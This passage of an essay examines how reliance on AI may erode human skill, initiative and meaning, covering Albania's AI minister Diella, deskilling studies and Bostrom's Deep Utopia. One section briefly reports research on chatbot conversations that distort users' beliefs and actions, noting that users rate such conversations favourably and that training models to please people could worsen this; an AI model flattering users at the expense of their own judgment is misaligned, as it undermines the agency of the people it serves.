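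There is little sign so far that Diella governs anything. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a government video message from November 2026, in which the avatar claimed to have had more than 3 million interactions with citizens and helped issue over 160,000 documents. The message described transforming procurement as a further and more ambitious task. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid. These services could be useful, but they are a clerk's work rather than a minister's, and much of this was still a plan fourteen months after the appointment.

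Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella, is suing for one million euros. She had agreed only to appear as the website's assistant, and says that strangers now call her Diella and think she is a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). By the project's first anniversary, investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella, as ABC Color reports in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations show why a machine that can't take bribes is not enough to make a tender honest, since people still build it, choose its data and write the rules it applies. They don't show that the software itself is corrupt.

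Rama has since changed the plan in a way that bears on Estlund's argument. When he announced a second assistant, Gjoni, in November 2026, he said the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", as originally planned. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand. Rama expects losing bidders to want to see every page at first, and hopes that people will gradually believe the winners deserved to win. That trust would be reasonable if the system proves reliable. But the right to check will protect bidders only as long as some of them still use it and can still judge a tender without Diella.

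## How relying on AI affects skill and initiative

The right to check a machine's decision is of little use to people who no longer know how to check it, and people can lose that knowledge without deciding to. A driver who uses satellite navigation every morning because it is quicker may find after some years that she can't cross her own city without it. While the device worked, she had no reason to notice what she was forgetting. People could lose agency in the same way, without anyone taking it from them, if they handed research, work and public decisions to AI.

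The driver has lost a skill, but she still decides where to go. Losing initiative, the readiness to start things without prompting, would be much more serious. It would also make it harder for people to replace what automation took away, because new projects need someone to begin them. Most of the evidence so far is about skill.

### From moral agents to moral patients

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues that automation could make adults less like moral agents and more like moral patients, who receive whatever others provide. He wrote the paper in 2017, before chatbots. Philosophers usually treat agency and patiency as statuses that a being either has or lacks. Danaher accepts that people will keep both statuses, but he thinks they can exercise their agency more or less, and he compares it to a muscle that wastes away without use. Spelled out, his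 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act as a moral agent, a person has to take in information, work out what to do, do it and learn from the result, guided by moral rules and values.
2. AI and robots take over some or all of these steps wherever people use them.
3. People are starting to use them in work, government and personal life, which together provide the main outlets for agency.
4. People who have less need to act will become less able and less willing to act.
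5. Liberal societies depend on their citizens' agency, so its decline threatens their basic values.

Danaher supports the last step with the history of moral progress, much of which consisted of recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, such as slaves and women. Liberal states also justify individual rights partly on the grounds that people can run their own lives. If people stopped doing so, the rights would seem less important.

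Danaher, who attacks paid work in his other writing, admits that losing an outlet for agency can be good for agency overall. Someone who no longer has to drive can put her attention elsewhere, and someone who loses a job might be free to do something more important. But he sees a basic income as a partly "agency-denying" solution, because people would receive money instead of earning it by producing something of value. He also doubts that they could turn to government as another outlet. His reason is much the same as his worry about algocracy, that officials who can't follow an algorithm's reasoning do little more than approve its decisions.

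The third step is the weakest, particularly its claim about personal life. People shut out of work and government could still make art, get fit and look after their friends, so the argument also has to show that they would lose agency in these activities. Danaher gives this claim a single paragraph, with dating services and fitness devices as his main examples. But a man who meets his wife through an algorithm still has to be a good husband, and a woman who goes running when her watch prompts her still does the running. Danaher concedes that some agency remains in these cases but objects that people are outsourcing the hard thinking. That objection is more plausible now than in 2017, since AI can also write people's love letters. It still needs evidence that people with such help go on to do less for themselves, because they might do more.

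Danaher also considers the objection that people control technology and could stop automating. He replies that the pressures behind automation, including profit, the pursuit of efficiency and people's psychological biases, are largely too strong for people to resist. He leaves some hope, because people who still have their agency can use it now to protect it.

### Capacity dissolution

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) explains how the fourth step might happen inside institutions. Yao imagines AI that perfectly carries out any task people specify but has no authority to choose the goals. If the AI keeps producing work while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it, Yao calls this "capacity dissolution".

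Losing agency differs from losing a skill. People who stop doing long division lose a skill but hardly any agency. Conversely, a country could keep its specialists and a formal right of appeal while most people no longer learned enough to use that right. Yao asks what people learn not to do when they repeatedly rely on AI, such as framing a question, comparing alternatives or dealing with an exception. A teacher with too many pupils might reasonably let a model draft her feedback, as might an overwhelmed public office that lets one sort its cases. But each time the model does the job well, people lose a chance to practise judgment. Because the feedback is clearer and the office is faster, the loss becomes apparent only when someone has to explain or refuse a decision.

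Yao compares relying on AI to the way citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives. Delegation is compatible with democracy as long as citizens can still understand, criticise and replace the people they elect. Otherwise, the country is a democracy only in name. Similarly, Yao doesn't expect everyone to become an expert on AI. Some people must be able to build the systems and others to interpret them, while the people affected need reasons they can use and a real way to object.

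The comparison doesn't settle how much ability is enough. Many voters know little about legislation, yet democracies still get rid of bad governments, partly because journalists and opposition politicians do much of the checking for them. Opposition politicians have a strong motive to find mistakes because they want to govern. Critics of an AI system that usually outperforms them would have no office to win, and there might be fewer of them in each generation. Heidari and Mohseni raise the same concern about scientists, whose community keeps its skills only by passing them on. Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure whether anyone is losing these abilities.

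### What keeps people motivated

Much of the research on motivation draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: to feel that they act willingly (autonomy), are effective (competence) and are connected to other people (relatedness). Activities that satisfy these needs tend to produce intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. In an experiment Deci published in 1971, he paid students to solve puzzles. When the payments stopped, they tended to spend less free time on the puzzles than they had before he paid them.

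Under this theory, AI can either harm or help motivation. A program that does the hard part of a task may leave a person feeling useless, but one that helps her do something she couldn't do before may make her feel more competent. The theory concerns people's experience, and a doctor can feel competent while her ability to work without AI declines. What the theory calls "autonomy" is also narrower than governing one's life by one's own reasons.

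In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues describe four online experiments with 3,562 participants, who did office-style tasks such as writing a post or a performance review. Some used a chatbot for the first task, then everyone did a different task alone. The chatbot improved people's work on the first task but not the second. In a *Harvard Business Review* summary, the researchers reported that when people moved from AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by 20 percent. People who worked alone throughout stayed about the same.

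People felt more in control when they went back to working alone, but their motivation did not recover, which suggests that a lack of autonomy was not the cause. A simpler explanation is that writing unaided feels slow and boring to someone who has just watched a machine do it. That boredom might fade after a day or two, but the experiments were too short to show whether it did. They also used small tasks set by strangers, which few people would care about much anyway.

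### Learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check code written by AI. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

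The programmers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the curious ones might have done better anyway.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger experiment by controlling what the AI would do. They gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 physics students at Harvard learned more, and in less time, from a carefully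 designed AI tutor than from an active-learning lesson.

So AI doesn't have to reduce skill, and developers already know something about how to prevent it. But students accept hints instead of complete answers because they have an exam to pass. An adult whose skills nobody needed would have no exam, and could always get the complete answer. She would have to want to learn for its own sake, which makes the finding about intrinsic motivation more worrying.

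### Doctors who work with AI

People can also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The date determined whether the clinics used the software, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

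In roughly three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

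However, other things changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The drop among the 14 male doctors was small enough to be due to chance.

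Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, below their old rate without it. They may have lost so much skill that AI made up only part of the difference, or patients in those months may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other factors, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

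A longer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025 (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

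| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change in either group between the first phase and the last. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. Their results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when tested, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary, more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability.

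The Norwegian result is reassuring but leaves some doubt. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm to their skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Okumura and colleagues studied a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors' results without AI didn't deteriorate. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish doctors as having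 stopped using AI and the least experienced as the worst affected, so it overstates the difference between the studies.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concludes that nobody yet knows how large or lasting any loss of skill is. That seems right, although the only direct study of lost skill he includes is the Polish one. In one trial he describes, doctors diagnosing written cases with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors using GPT-4 would have scored higher if they had deferred to it more. Other doctors in his review followed bad advice from AI even after training in how to use it. These results suggest that people don't automatically defer to machines, but that training doesn't reliably stop them from doing so.

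### What people do with chatbots

The experiments cover tasks that somebody else set, but Danaher's weakest step is about private life, where people decide for themselves what to ask. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to look for conversations that could leave people holding false beliefs, making value judgments that weren't really theirs, or acting in ways that didn't fit their values. A clear example is someone who asks for the exact words to send to a partner and sends them unchanged.

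About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder cases were more common, at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, and were most frequent in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health. Even at the rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

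Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which is more troubling than how often those conversations occurred. A company that trains its models to please people could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, and users wouldn't complain. But the transcripts show only a risk of disempowerment, because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened next. Someone who asks AI to write a difficult message may still write later ones herself.

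Interview findings are more hopeful. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, the participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Most said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A German flight attendant used it to get past a gap in her skills and start making music. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were good, and said he no longer felt that things were out of his control.

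These gains also explained why people put up with AI's mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner in the study, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, because she believed it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people decide how to use AI based more on how capable it makes them feel than on how reliable it is.

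This is good evidence that help from AI need not make people passive. The flight attendant started something new, which is the initiative that Danaher expects people to lose. AI also seems to have satisfied what self-determination theory calls the need for competence. Losing skill in one area can also be worthwhile if it lets someone do more in another, as it is for a driver who uses satellite navigation to explore places she would never have visited with a map.

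But the participants were reporting feelings, and they had chosen to use AI daily, so the study would have missed anyone who gave up AI because it made them feel helpless. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. Still, the researchers warn that some gains may be illusory and that a boost now may come with weaker abilities later. Some participants feared the same. An American named Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. A woman named Lila kept revising her emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its writing would be better than hers.

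The participants also gained much less power over institutions than over their own affairs, and most didn't feel that AI helped them influence government, the labour market or technology. Elsa, a German actor and writer, said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." People could therefore feel more and more capable in their own lives while losing their say in public decisions.

### From hours to a lifetime

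Some of these experiments lasted less than a day, the Polish comparison covered about six months, and the longest colonoscopy studies covered about three years. Research on satellite navigation has run for about as long. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers. Those who had used GPS most had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Among the 13 retested three years later, spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS most. A sample of 13 is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that small effects of habit can build up.

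Researchers can't estimate the lifetime effect of using AI by multiplying its effect over an afternoon. If each hour with AI made people slightly less motivated and the losses added up, office workers would have almost no motivation left by now. People get used to tools, and many learn when to put them aside. Go players even seem to have improved by studying the moves of programs that beat them. But a short study of single tasks can't detect gradual changes in what people attempt, such as whether they still plan their own holidays, form their own opinions on new laws or try to mend things.

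The studies also tested people whose skills were still needed. The Polish doctors had to be able to work without AI on some days, and their patients' health depended on it, which gave them a strong reason to stay alert. That reason would disappear if AI were always available and always better. If skills declined slightly even when people had to use them, they would probably decline further when nobody had to. But people who paint or climb for pleasure keep practising without being needed, so the decline would be worst in skills that people have only because they are useful.

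The age at which people start relying on AI probably matters more than the length of any study. The Norwegian results suggest that a doctor with 28 years of experience who becomes careless can recover her old standard if she stops relying on AI. Someone who never learned to do the work alone has no such standard to recover. The programmers and the Turkish students are closer to that situation, although they had learned a good deal before they used AI. Children born when ChatGPT was released, in November 2022, are only about four years old.

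## Meaning in a world where no effort is needed

Forgetting how to do something causes practical harm only if somebody may need to do it later. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where nobody will, because obedient AI has solved every practical problem. People there can also alter their bodies and minds as they like. This goes well beyond the numbered argument, in which AI takes over only discovery, production and government. But Bostrom's world is a good test of premise 4, the claim that nothing else fully replaces what people would lose. A source of meaning that survives there should also survive in a milder world, unless it depends on technology the milder world lacks.

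### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls people shallowly redundant when machines do all the paid work. A former bricklayer would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Portuguese. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem, which a better culture of leisure could solve. He told Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that such a culture would value enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness, and that schools would have to teach very different things. Aristotle similarly said that leisure takes training.

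People are deeply redundant when they have no practical reason to do even these things for themselves. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots in the bloodstream could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit their brains to add knowledge and skills. The bricklayer could go to bed unfit and wake up athletic and fluent in a new language. He could still go running or study verbs, but he would need a reason other than fitness or fluency.

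Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could be a perfect substitute parent, so that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". This assumes that a child gains nothing from being with her own parents in particular. She might reasonably prefer a clumsy bedtime story from her father to a flawless one from a machine. Bostrom allows a similar exception for a child's drawing, which parents value because their child drew it, so human effort may never be completely redundant.

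In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People have to pay the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their lives structure. Jahoda made a similar claim about jobs, but the world Bostrom describes removes the other demands as well.

### Bostrom's five defences

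Bostrom thinks life in this world could still be wonderful, and he offers five "rings of defence" against the charge that it would be pointless.

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he suspects may matter more than anything else on his list. Brain engineering could produce far better feelings than drugs do, without the squalor people associate with addiction. In "Book Review: Deep Utopia", the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a walk through the woods at sunrise that feels like the birth of a first child. Pleasure of this kind doesn't depend on achieving anything useful, so people could still have it when their work is no longer needed. But meaning is by definition something beyond pleasure, so more pleasure can't supply it.

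Rich experience gives people something worth enjoying. People with enhanced minds could take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness that nobody can now appreciate. Bostrom points out that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of this. He isn't sure whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of art that interested them, but he notes that simpler pleasures are renewable, since "you can always put another kettle on". However rich these experiences are, though, the people having them are still passive.

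The third defence is activity that people value for its own sake, such as dancing or gardening, which makes them participants again. But many activities lose some of their appeal once they have no use. A gardener may love digging, but she usually also wants it to be useful. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, takes this loss of appeal to be one of Bostrom's findings, with shopping, exercise and learning among the examples.

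Artificial purposes give people an aim again. A golfer could carry her ball to each of the 18 holes, but she decides to use only clubs, which gives her something to plan for and possibly fail at. (The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games in a similar way, as the next section explains.) People in Bostrom's world could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from AI. But adopting a goal can't make it matter to anyone else whether they reach it.

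Ties to culture and other people fill some of that gap. Suppose a woman wants her brother to be happy, and he wants her to write his wedding speech herself. A machine's speech wouldn't give him what he wants, even if it were better. Likewise, a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its traditions going. Bostrom compares "quiet values" like honouring one's ancestors to stars in daylight, because urgent needs outshine them.

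This is the strongest of the five defences because it gives people something to do that no machine can do for them. It can also become contrived. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber will have someone to save. Bostrom admits that the simplest version is "a little bit hokey", but says subtler ones are already common, and the wedding speech seems to be one. A more serious problem is that the defence works only if people keep wanting things from one another. If the brother stopped caring who wrote the speech, his sister would lose her purpose. Bostrom expects AI companions to become more compelling than many human ones, and wonders whether the preference for real people is just a habit of older generations.

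### Boredom and a boring life

People who could edit their own minds would never have to be bored. Bostrom takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a man called Peer exists as software and can choose what delights him. For a time he delights in making wooden furniture legs, and he has made well over a hundred thousand. Peer has removed the feeling of boredom, but his life could still be boring, because that depends on what he does all day and not on whether he enjoys it.

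Engineers could also make people feel that their lives were full of meaning. Alexander notes that some people already describe a drug trip as the most meaningful experience they have had. He describes the worry that such feelings could be wrong, like those of someone devoted to a fraudulent healer.

Editing away discontent also removes evidence about whether a person is living well. Boredom can be a sign that she is wasting her time, and once she has made herself content with everything, her contentment no longer shows that her life is going well. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Bostrom's solution to a similar problem with pain, in which a layer of invisible sensors would pull a person's hand off a hot plate without hurting her. A warning system for wasted lives would be much harder to design, because people agree that hot plates are dangerous but disagree about which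 lives are wasted.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known attempt to show that people want more than good feelings. The imaginary machine could make a woman believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while her body floated in a tank. She wouldn't know she was in the machine, and everybody else could use one too, so nobody would need her outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Philosophers long treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students preferred reality when asked Nozick's question.

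But they may have preferred it partly because it was the life they already had. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. The prison is a good reason to stay in the machine whatever one thinks of reality, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports this result without mentioning it. The more revealing result is that half of the students still chose the machine when real life meant being a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard's chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) again offers status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, as an alternative to Nozick's explanation.

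Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 77 students, 54.5 percent thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine, so students could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality.

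The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism of the design is fair, but participants also had to explain their choices, and Rowland found that only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference. Together, the experiments suggest that many people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure, and that bias exaggerated the original result.

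People in Bostrom's deep utopia can have real friends and really climb mountains, so they are not in an experience machine. Even a simulated world might let them act. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who observes that people in interactive virtual worlds make real choices instead of following a script. But people in deep utopia have no practical need for anything they do.

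Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which is closer to obedient AI. It would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. If she wanted to cure a disease, the patients would really recover, but she would have played no part. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. People weren't asked about this machine in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how much people value doing things themselves.

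### The last man

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Friedrich Nietzsche described with contempt the kind of person who might be perfectly happy in deep utopia. This "last man" looks after his health, enjoys small pleasures, avoids quarrels and believes that he has invented happiness. He no longer understands what it means to long for something or create it.

Francis Fukuyama, in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), used this figure to warn about the success of liberal democracy. Following Plato, he believed people have *thymos*, a part of the soul that wants others to recognise its worth. Democracies recognise everyone as equal, but some people want to be recognised as better than others. Fukuyama feared that peace and prosperity might turn citizens into last men, and that ambitious people with no just cause left to fight for would rebel out of boredom, "for the sake of struggle".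 He thought business, politics and dangerous sports gave such people safer outlets for their ambition.

If AI ran companies and governments better than people could, it would take away two of those outlets and leave sports. People could prevent the restlessness by editing out their ambition, but they would then be choosing to become last men. Bostrom's world therefore makes it harder to avoid both of Fukuyama's dangers.

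Nietzsche's contempt isn't an argument by itself. Much of it was for equality and ordinary comfort, which most readers have good reason to value, and a contented man who is kind to his neighbours hardly deserves it. His description is more useful as a test of whether someone cares about anything besides his own comfort. A person who doesn't has little meaning in his life on most theories, but people in deep utopia could care about many other things.

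### A botanist with nothing to discover

Ines, a hypothetical amateur botanist in Bostrom's world, spends most mornings in a wet meadow, drawing mosses and sedges and identifying them with a hand lens. AI mapped every plant there long ago, so anything she finds out is already known, and nobody uses her drawings. AI could also put all of that knowledge into her head overnight, but she has declined because she likes finding things out. She has left the rest of her mind unaltered too.

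On Taylor's subjective theory, Ines's life has meaning because she longs to do what she does. So does Peer's, and his longing is no more artificial than that of Taylor's Sisyphus. The theory makes meaning very easy to obtain, since people could install a passion for anything. It can also make meaning fragile. If what Ines really loves is the hope of finding a plant nobody has seen, she may stop caring once she accepts that she never will.

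Objective theories of meaning differ on whether Ines's life is meaningful. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that on Metz's theory a fully meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Ines contributes nothing of practical value, so on that theory her life isn't fully meaningful. Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. On his own theory, meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", and such a person can have a meaningful life without producing anything.

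An objective theory could also count Ines's growing understanding of plants as valuable in itself. But AI could give her the same understanding overnight, so the value of understanding doesn't explain why she should spend her mornings in the meadow. The theory can explain that only if it also matters that she worked things out herself, as it does on Bradford's account of achievement.

On Wolf's combined theory, plants are worthy of Ines's love, so whether her life is meaningful depends on how she engages with them. Wolf's examples of engagement include creating, protecting, promoting and honouring the thing one loves. Machines protect the meadow better than Ines could, but she still honours it through years of close attention, so her life is probably meaningful on this theory. Peer's life is not, because another identical furniture leg isn't worth that much devotion.

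On a religious theory, the answer depends on what God wants from Ines. Carl Linnaeus believed that he was revealing the order of God's creation, and Ines could study plants as praise even if a machine had already described them. If God instead wanted her to look after the earth, the answer would depend on whether machines had left any of that work for her to do. If God doesn't exist, her life has no meaning on this theory, but neither did Linnaeus's.

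| Theory | Ines | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Meaningful as long as she cares | Meaningful as long as he cares |
| Objective, requiring a contribution | Lacks an important part of meaning | Lacks it too |
| Objective, counting appreciation or understanding | Meaningful | Little or no meaning |
| Combined | Probably meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Religious | Meaningful if her study serves God's purpose | Meaningful only if his work does |

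So deep redundancy removes meaning from Ines's life mainly on theories that require her to contribute something. Anyone who thinks life in utopia would be meaningless has to defend such a theory, not just point out that what she discovers is already known. Most amateur naturalists today identify species that other people named long ago, and we don't usually think that makes their hobby meaningless.

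But today's naturalists can send their records to conservationists, who use them. Ines might well prefer a world in which one of her drawings settled a question. If so, discovery and usefulness would add meaning to her life, and she has lost something that appreciation doesn't fully replace. That supports premise 4, but it doesn't show that her life is empty.

### Objections to Bostrom's account

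Hammerton likes Bostrom's book but thinks it doesn't complete its central comparison. Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. He also doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Hammerton replies on Bostrom's behalf that technical value theory wasn't the book's purpose.

A better reply is that some comparisons don't need an exact scale. Bostrom says in the interview that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough to want his world, and few parents would keep childhood leukaemia so that doctors could have a purpose. That is a reason to prefer his world to the present, but it doesn't help with what may be the real choice, between his world and one where AI has also ended disease but people have kept some important roles for themselves.

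The economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom tests utopia against the values of people like himself, whom Hanson describes as left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Other societies have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The LessWrong post quotes this complaint with approval and adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which it calls a stronger argument than those Bostrom develops at length. Davis thinks that people who could redesign themselves would not stay recognisably human, so it makes little sense to ask how creatures like us would pass the time.

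They are probably right that values would change. But people alive now have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and they can only use the values they have. They can also reasonably ask whether a change of values would be an improvement or just an adjustment to having nothing to do. Hanson's objection is stronger against confident predictions that later generations would be miserable. He also doubts that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. That is a good reason to think the scenario unlikely, but it doesn't affect how good the scenario would be.

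Alexander thinks that Bostrom's remaining sources of purpose might also disappear. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and competitions would lose their suspense. If people learned which religion was true, going to church might feel like paying taxes. He also complains that the book contains several stories but none set in utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one in which the characters' lives seemed both happy and meaningful.

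The weightlifter could choose not to look at the prediction, as people who record a football match avoid hearing the score, and she would still have to do the lifting. The example of religion is weaker than it looks, because the believers in Bostrom's comparison with heaven know that God exists and worship out of love. They could give thanks even if they had nothing to ask for. On the missing story, Bostrom told Kirkus Reviews, in *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, that the friends who attend lectures and talk at a hot spring in his book are "a fragment of utopia". Their life is attractive, but it would be possible with shallow redundancy, so Alexander's challenge still applies to deep redundancy.

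Alexander prefers zones without the technology, where a climber who falls can die, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. Such zones would restore danger, though the climber would know that she had chosen it and that her society could have saved her. He asks whether the law should allow zones with no way to call for help, and suggests that arguing about questions like this could itself give people something meaningful to do. That seems right, because these are choices about which ends to pursue, and accurate predictions alone can't settle them.

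Other readers doubt that any world could be "solved". Scientific answers have always raised new questions, and possible ideas may multiply faster than anyone can explore them. The LessWrong post also notes that a growing population could use up the abundance, a problem Bostrom raises but doesn't resolve. Some desires also conflict, since two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht. Bostrom accepts this because a solved world, as he defines it, doesn't have to satisfy every preference.

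The best reply is that the worry holds even if problems never run out, as long as people can't help with the ones that are left. Alexander pictures a future in which the remaining science needs a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an artificial brain the size of Jupiter. Botany could have endless open questions, and Ines still couldn't answer any before the machines did.

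## Games, relationships and other activities that need no useful result

People who can't help with any of the remaining problems can still play chess, climb a hill or spend the afternoon with a friend. Premise 4 of the numbered argument is that such activities can't fully replace a useful contribution. The philosopher Bernard Suits strongly disagreed, and thought people in an ideal world would do nothing but play games.

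### What a game is

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition requires a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and a player who accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. He was replying to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that games have no common essence, only family resemblances.

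In a 200-metre race, the goal is to cross a line before the other runners. The quickest route would be straight across the infield, but the runners accept a rule against it because they want to race. In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka contrasts players with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer's method is also inefficient, but he wishes he didn't have to use it, so he isn't playing. If he bought a harvester but kept using his scythe because he preferred it, harvesting would become a game.

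### Suits's utopia

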